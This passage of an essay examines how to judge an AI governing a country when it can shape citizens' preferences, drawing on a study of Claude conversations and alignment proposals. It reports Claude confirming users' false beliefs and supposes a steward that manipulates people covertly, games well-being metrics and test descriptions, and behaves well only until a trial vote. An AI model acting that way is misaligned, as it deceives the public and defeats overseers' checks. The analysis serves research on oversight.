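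Several of the objectives also require knowing what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Doing nothing is a clear option for a chatbot, which can stay silent. But a steward that runs the schools has to teach something, and if it stopped paying nurses, it would still be interfering in people's lives. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, and recommend extra caution where it is.

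Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children whose preferences are changing even though they haven't solved the theoretical problem.

### What chatbot users rate highly

No AI governs a country, so the closest evidence comes from chatbots. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used AI models to rate the conversations for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let it make or script decisions that should have reflected the user's own values. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one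 level of a human's on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that they were prophets. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, the most common subject.

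Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users had done something that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

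To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got above-average ratings for all three kinds of risk, as did conversations in which users seemed to have already adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values.

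The difference is probably due to whether people noticed the harm. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks Claude has helped her see the truth, while someone who has sent a cruel message to her sister can see what it did. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. The high ratings are harder to explain that way. We would expect them from Colburn's account of covert influence, because people can't object to an influence they don't know about.

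The ratings have other weaknesses. Users chose whether to give one, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Risky conversations became more common over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models were newer, the users were different, or people had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

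Developers usually reward a chatbot using a separate preference model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer, rather than using users' ratings directly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over users' judgements, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as risky as answers picked at random, so it neither favoured such answers, as users apparently do, nor discouraged them.

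### When approval and benefit come apart

Experiments can test more directly whether people benefit from what they like. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which talking to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict with someone made people less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite two randomised trials of longer-term AI use from the same year, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being, although Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed personal advice from AI.

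Older evidence comes from social media, whose algorithms decide what billions of people see. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which researchers randomly chose people to deactivate their Facebook accounts. Those who did so became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, although they had presumably been using Facebook because they wanted to. They also followed the news less, so part of their extra happiness may have come from knowing less about what was going on. A steward's critics would distrust that kind of happiness.

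### From chatbot users to citizens

These studies are a poor guide to how much influence a steward would have. Users start conversations with Claude and can stop at any time, and those in the risky conversations mostly asked for the validation or instructions they got. Citizens would not have asked the steward to change their minds, and could not end their contact with it. The steward has also had much longer to influence people, having run the schools for twenty years, whereas a conversation with Claude may last an hour.

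In other respects, citizens would be harder to mislead. The false beliefs that Claude risked encouraging were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, such as whether an ex-husband was a narcissist. A user discussing this alone with Claude has nobody to correct her. But everyone in the steward's country uses the same hospitals, so if the steward told them that waiting times had fallen, they could check by comparing their experiences.

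The rates are even weaker evidence about a steward, since they depend on how Anthropic trained Claude. A chatbot trained only to win a thumbs up might do much worse, and a steward trained for something other than approval might do better. Also, people rate a conversation when it ends, but they answer a life satisfaction survey after they have lived with the consequences. By then harms have had more time to show, but people have also had more time to adapt.

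People's approval need not fall when an AI has misled them, so long as they haven't noticed. This finding should carry over from chatbots to an AI steward, because it depends more on people than on chatbots. A steward that learnt from approval would therefore learn to avoid influencing people in ways they notice and resent, but might keep influencing them in other ways. After twenty years, satisfaction surveys could miss most of its remaining influence.

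### Rewarding good conduct instead of satisfaction

If satisfaction is a dangerous target, designers need a different one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI should not target people's preferences at all, partly because, as Sen and Nussbaum observed, preferences adapt to what is available. They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

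The main example is a personal assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what its user wants, leaves hard choices to her, and refuses to help her hurt other people. It lets her values change as she reflects and explores, without manipulating them. For a steward, the standards might include publishing its accounts, treating citizens equally, and never using schools to reduce the demand for elections. Satisfaction surveys would still show which services people dislike, but the steward would gain nothing by raising the score.

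Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what the standards should be. That works badly if the negotiations take place in the steward's twentieth year, after it has influenced most of the negotiators. A rule against manipulation must also distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious where to draw the line.

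They would probably object to having an AI steward at all. They argue that a single AI planning for everybody would be less efficient than many separate decision-makers and would probably end up imposing its creators' values. They prefer many AI systems with different jobs and different standards. This would also make satisfaction better evidence, because no single system would control the schools, the news and the survey. But if designers separately rewarded the AI running the schools and the AI running the news for keeping people satisfied, each could still learn to lower people's expectations without coordinating with the other.

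A record of someone's choices looks the same whether she puts her career first out of ambition or because of social pressure. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems use "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from addictions, fads and the effects of manipulation, and would record people's reasons for their values. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical. The young teacher would be a hard case for it, because she would call her shame at wanting to vote one of her values and could give the reasons she learnt at school.

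### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran doubt that an AI can avoid influencing people, so they propose five limits on how it does so. Within these limits, the AI would try to improve people's well-being, which it can only estimate. Each limit could still allow contentment that comes from people adapting to their circumstances.

| Limit | How adapted contentment could pass |
|---|---|
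| A person's immediate wants, goals and values should not conflict too much | Someone who has stopped wanting what she can't have feels less conflict |
| She should not look back on what happened with regret | Bob the conspiracy theorist regrets nothing |
| The AI should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been | The change may be slow, or the comparison may be a poor one |
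| Factual errors that affect her preferences should not grow | The steward can teach people not to care about voting without saying anything false |
| The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open | A steward that is sure nobody wants a university may close it |

The AI would have to respect all five limits at once, so a change that one limit allows may still violate another. Bob, for example, has no regrets, but his new beliefs are false and his preferences have changed a great deal.

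The limit on moving people's preferences has the best chance of catching a steward. Each year, an observer would calculate

gap = difference between people's preferences under the steward and under a baseline.

Kanwal and Tran would cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the yearly gaps. Suppose people rate the importance of voting at 8 out of 10 before the steward takes power, and would have kept doing so without it. The caps are 1.5 points for the gap and 10 for the sum. A steward that lowered the rating by 2 points in its first year would break the first cap immediately. One that lowered it by 0.1 points a year could continue for thirteen years, when the gap would be 1.3 and the sum 9.1. It would break a cap only in the fourteenth year, after a generation of children had gone through its schools.

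This depends on the baseline and the caps, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where people's existing preferences are harmful. If the steward took over a country where women had learnt to expect little, strict caps would stop it from encouraging them to expect more.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants that it has induced. The more an AI influences what people want, the less their choices show about their welfare, and the more we need independent measures of well-being and ways to contest and reverse the AI's decisions. Ruan would judge an AI by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. The results would form a profile covering health, money, relationships and other matters, with minimums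 set so that gains in one area can't make up for a shortfall in another.

This has the same strengths and weaknesses as Nussbaum's list, and Ruan does not say how to set the minimums or weigh the parts of the profile. Rewarding the steward for its results on the profile would also give it new incentives to manipulate them. If hospital deaths counted, for example, the steward could send dying patients home. An independent measure is most trustworthy when the steward is not rewarded for its results, but then people can use the measure only to decide whether to keep the steward, not to train it to do better.

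### Standards that people record before the steward takes power

Judgements collected from people before the AI steward takes power are safe from its influence, like the list of rights in the old constitution. In the year before the steward takes power, an outside organisation could ask thousands of citizens to rate descriptions of possible futures, such as a country with excellent hospitals but no universities or parliament. The organisation would keep the answers abroad. Twenty years later, it would find the description that best matches the actual country and check how citizens rated it.

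If people had rated that future 3 out of 10 and now rate their country 7, something has changed their judgement. Having their earlier answers in writing matters because people may misremember what they used to think, as the Ontario smokers misremembered their smoking.

This method's weakness is that the answers could be as prejudiced as the old constitution. Using them means judging the steward by citizens' initial preferences, which risks the lock-in that Bob's case illustrates. Citizens who had never had a decent hospital may have underrated hospitals. They also couldn't describe what they couldn't imagine, such as a medicine or a form of manipulation not yet invented. A drop in standards is therefore a reason to investigate, but the old answers alone can't show whether people have learnt something or merely adapted.

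The steward might also find out what the descriptions said and match a popular one in form only. A parliament with no powers would fit a description that mentioned only a parliament. The organisation could reduce this risk by keeping some descriptions secret, but it would then be asking citizens to trust a test they can't inspect.

### Populations outside its influence

People elsewhere can show how preferences would have changed without the steward. Suppose that, over the twenty years, the average importance people attach to voting falls from 8 to 5 in the steward's country and from 8 to 7 in similar countries. The steward's apparent effect is

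(5 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −2.

This removes changes that happened everywhere, such as general disillusionment with politicians. It matches the objective of an AI serving the preferences people would have developed without it. Unlike the recorded standards, it lets people's views develop over time.

But the calculation assumes that the countries would otherwise have changed in the same way. A war or the discovery of a gas field in one of them could produce the same difference. The comparison population's preferences may also be no better. If the neighbouring government taught its citizens to fear foreigners, the steward would look manipulative for not doing the same.

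People whom no similar AI has influenced may also become hard to find. Sharma and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. If the neighbours' children learnt from the same AI model that runs the steward's schools, both populations could lose interest in voting together, and comparing them would show no difference.

A country could create its own comparison by having provinces join the steward's government at different times, in an order drawn by lot. The provinces would share a language and a history, and nobody could choose to put the most contented ones first. But news and people cross provincial borders, so the late provinces would feel some of the steward's influence before they joined. The steward would also have a reason to treat the early provinces unusually well until the others had joined.

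### Trial periods that people can end

A trial period lets people compare life under the steward with life without it. The steward might govern for three years and a caretaker government for the next year, and citizens would then vote on whether to bring the steward back. The Facebook experiment made a similar comparison possible on a small scale, because people left the service for a while and found out what life was like without it.

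Contentment during a trial is also more informative, because Laurin's experiments suggest that people are less inclined to rationalise rule that they know they can soon end.

A short trial can also reduce the steward's incentive to change people. An AI that would earn 100 points by exposing Bob to conspiracy theories three times would gain nothing if it could expose him only twice. But this works only if the steward doesn't expect to win the vote. If it expects to return for another twenty years, it has as much reason to influence people as it would without a trial, and it also has a reason to behave well until the trial ends.

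Ending the trial may also not undo its effects. Bob recovers as soon as the AI leaves him alone, but in the cases covered by Carroll and colleagues' proof, people never return to their original preferences. Citizens who came to see elections as childish during the three years might still see them that way at the vote. The caretaker year could mislead them too, because any change of government is disruptive and can lower satisfaction for a while, as it did in East Germany.

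The longer the trial lasts, the harder it becomes to end. After three years, most of the country's experienced officials would still be able to run the ministries, but after twenty, many would have retired and nobody would have trained their replacements. Even citizens who disliked the steward might then vote to keep it. The caretaker government would therefore need to employ and train officials throughout the trial, which is expensive and may look wasteful while the steward is doing well. The law should also make the steward's power end automatically on a fixed date, so that removing it doesn't require majority support from the people it has influenced.
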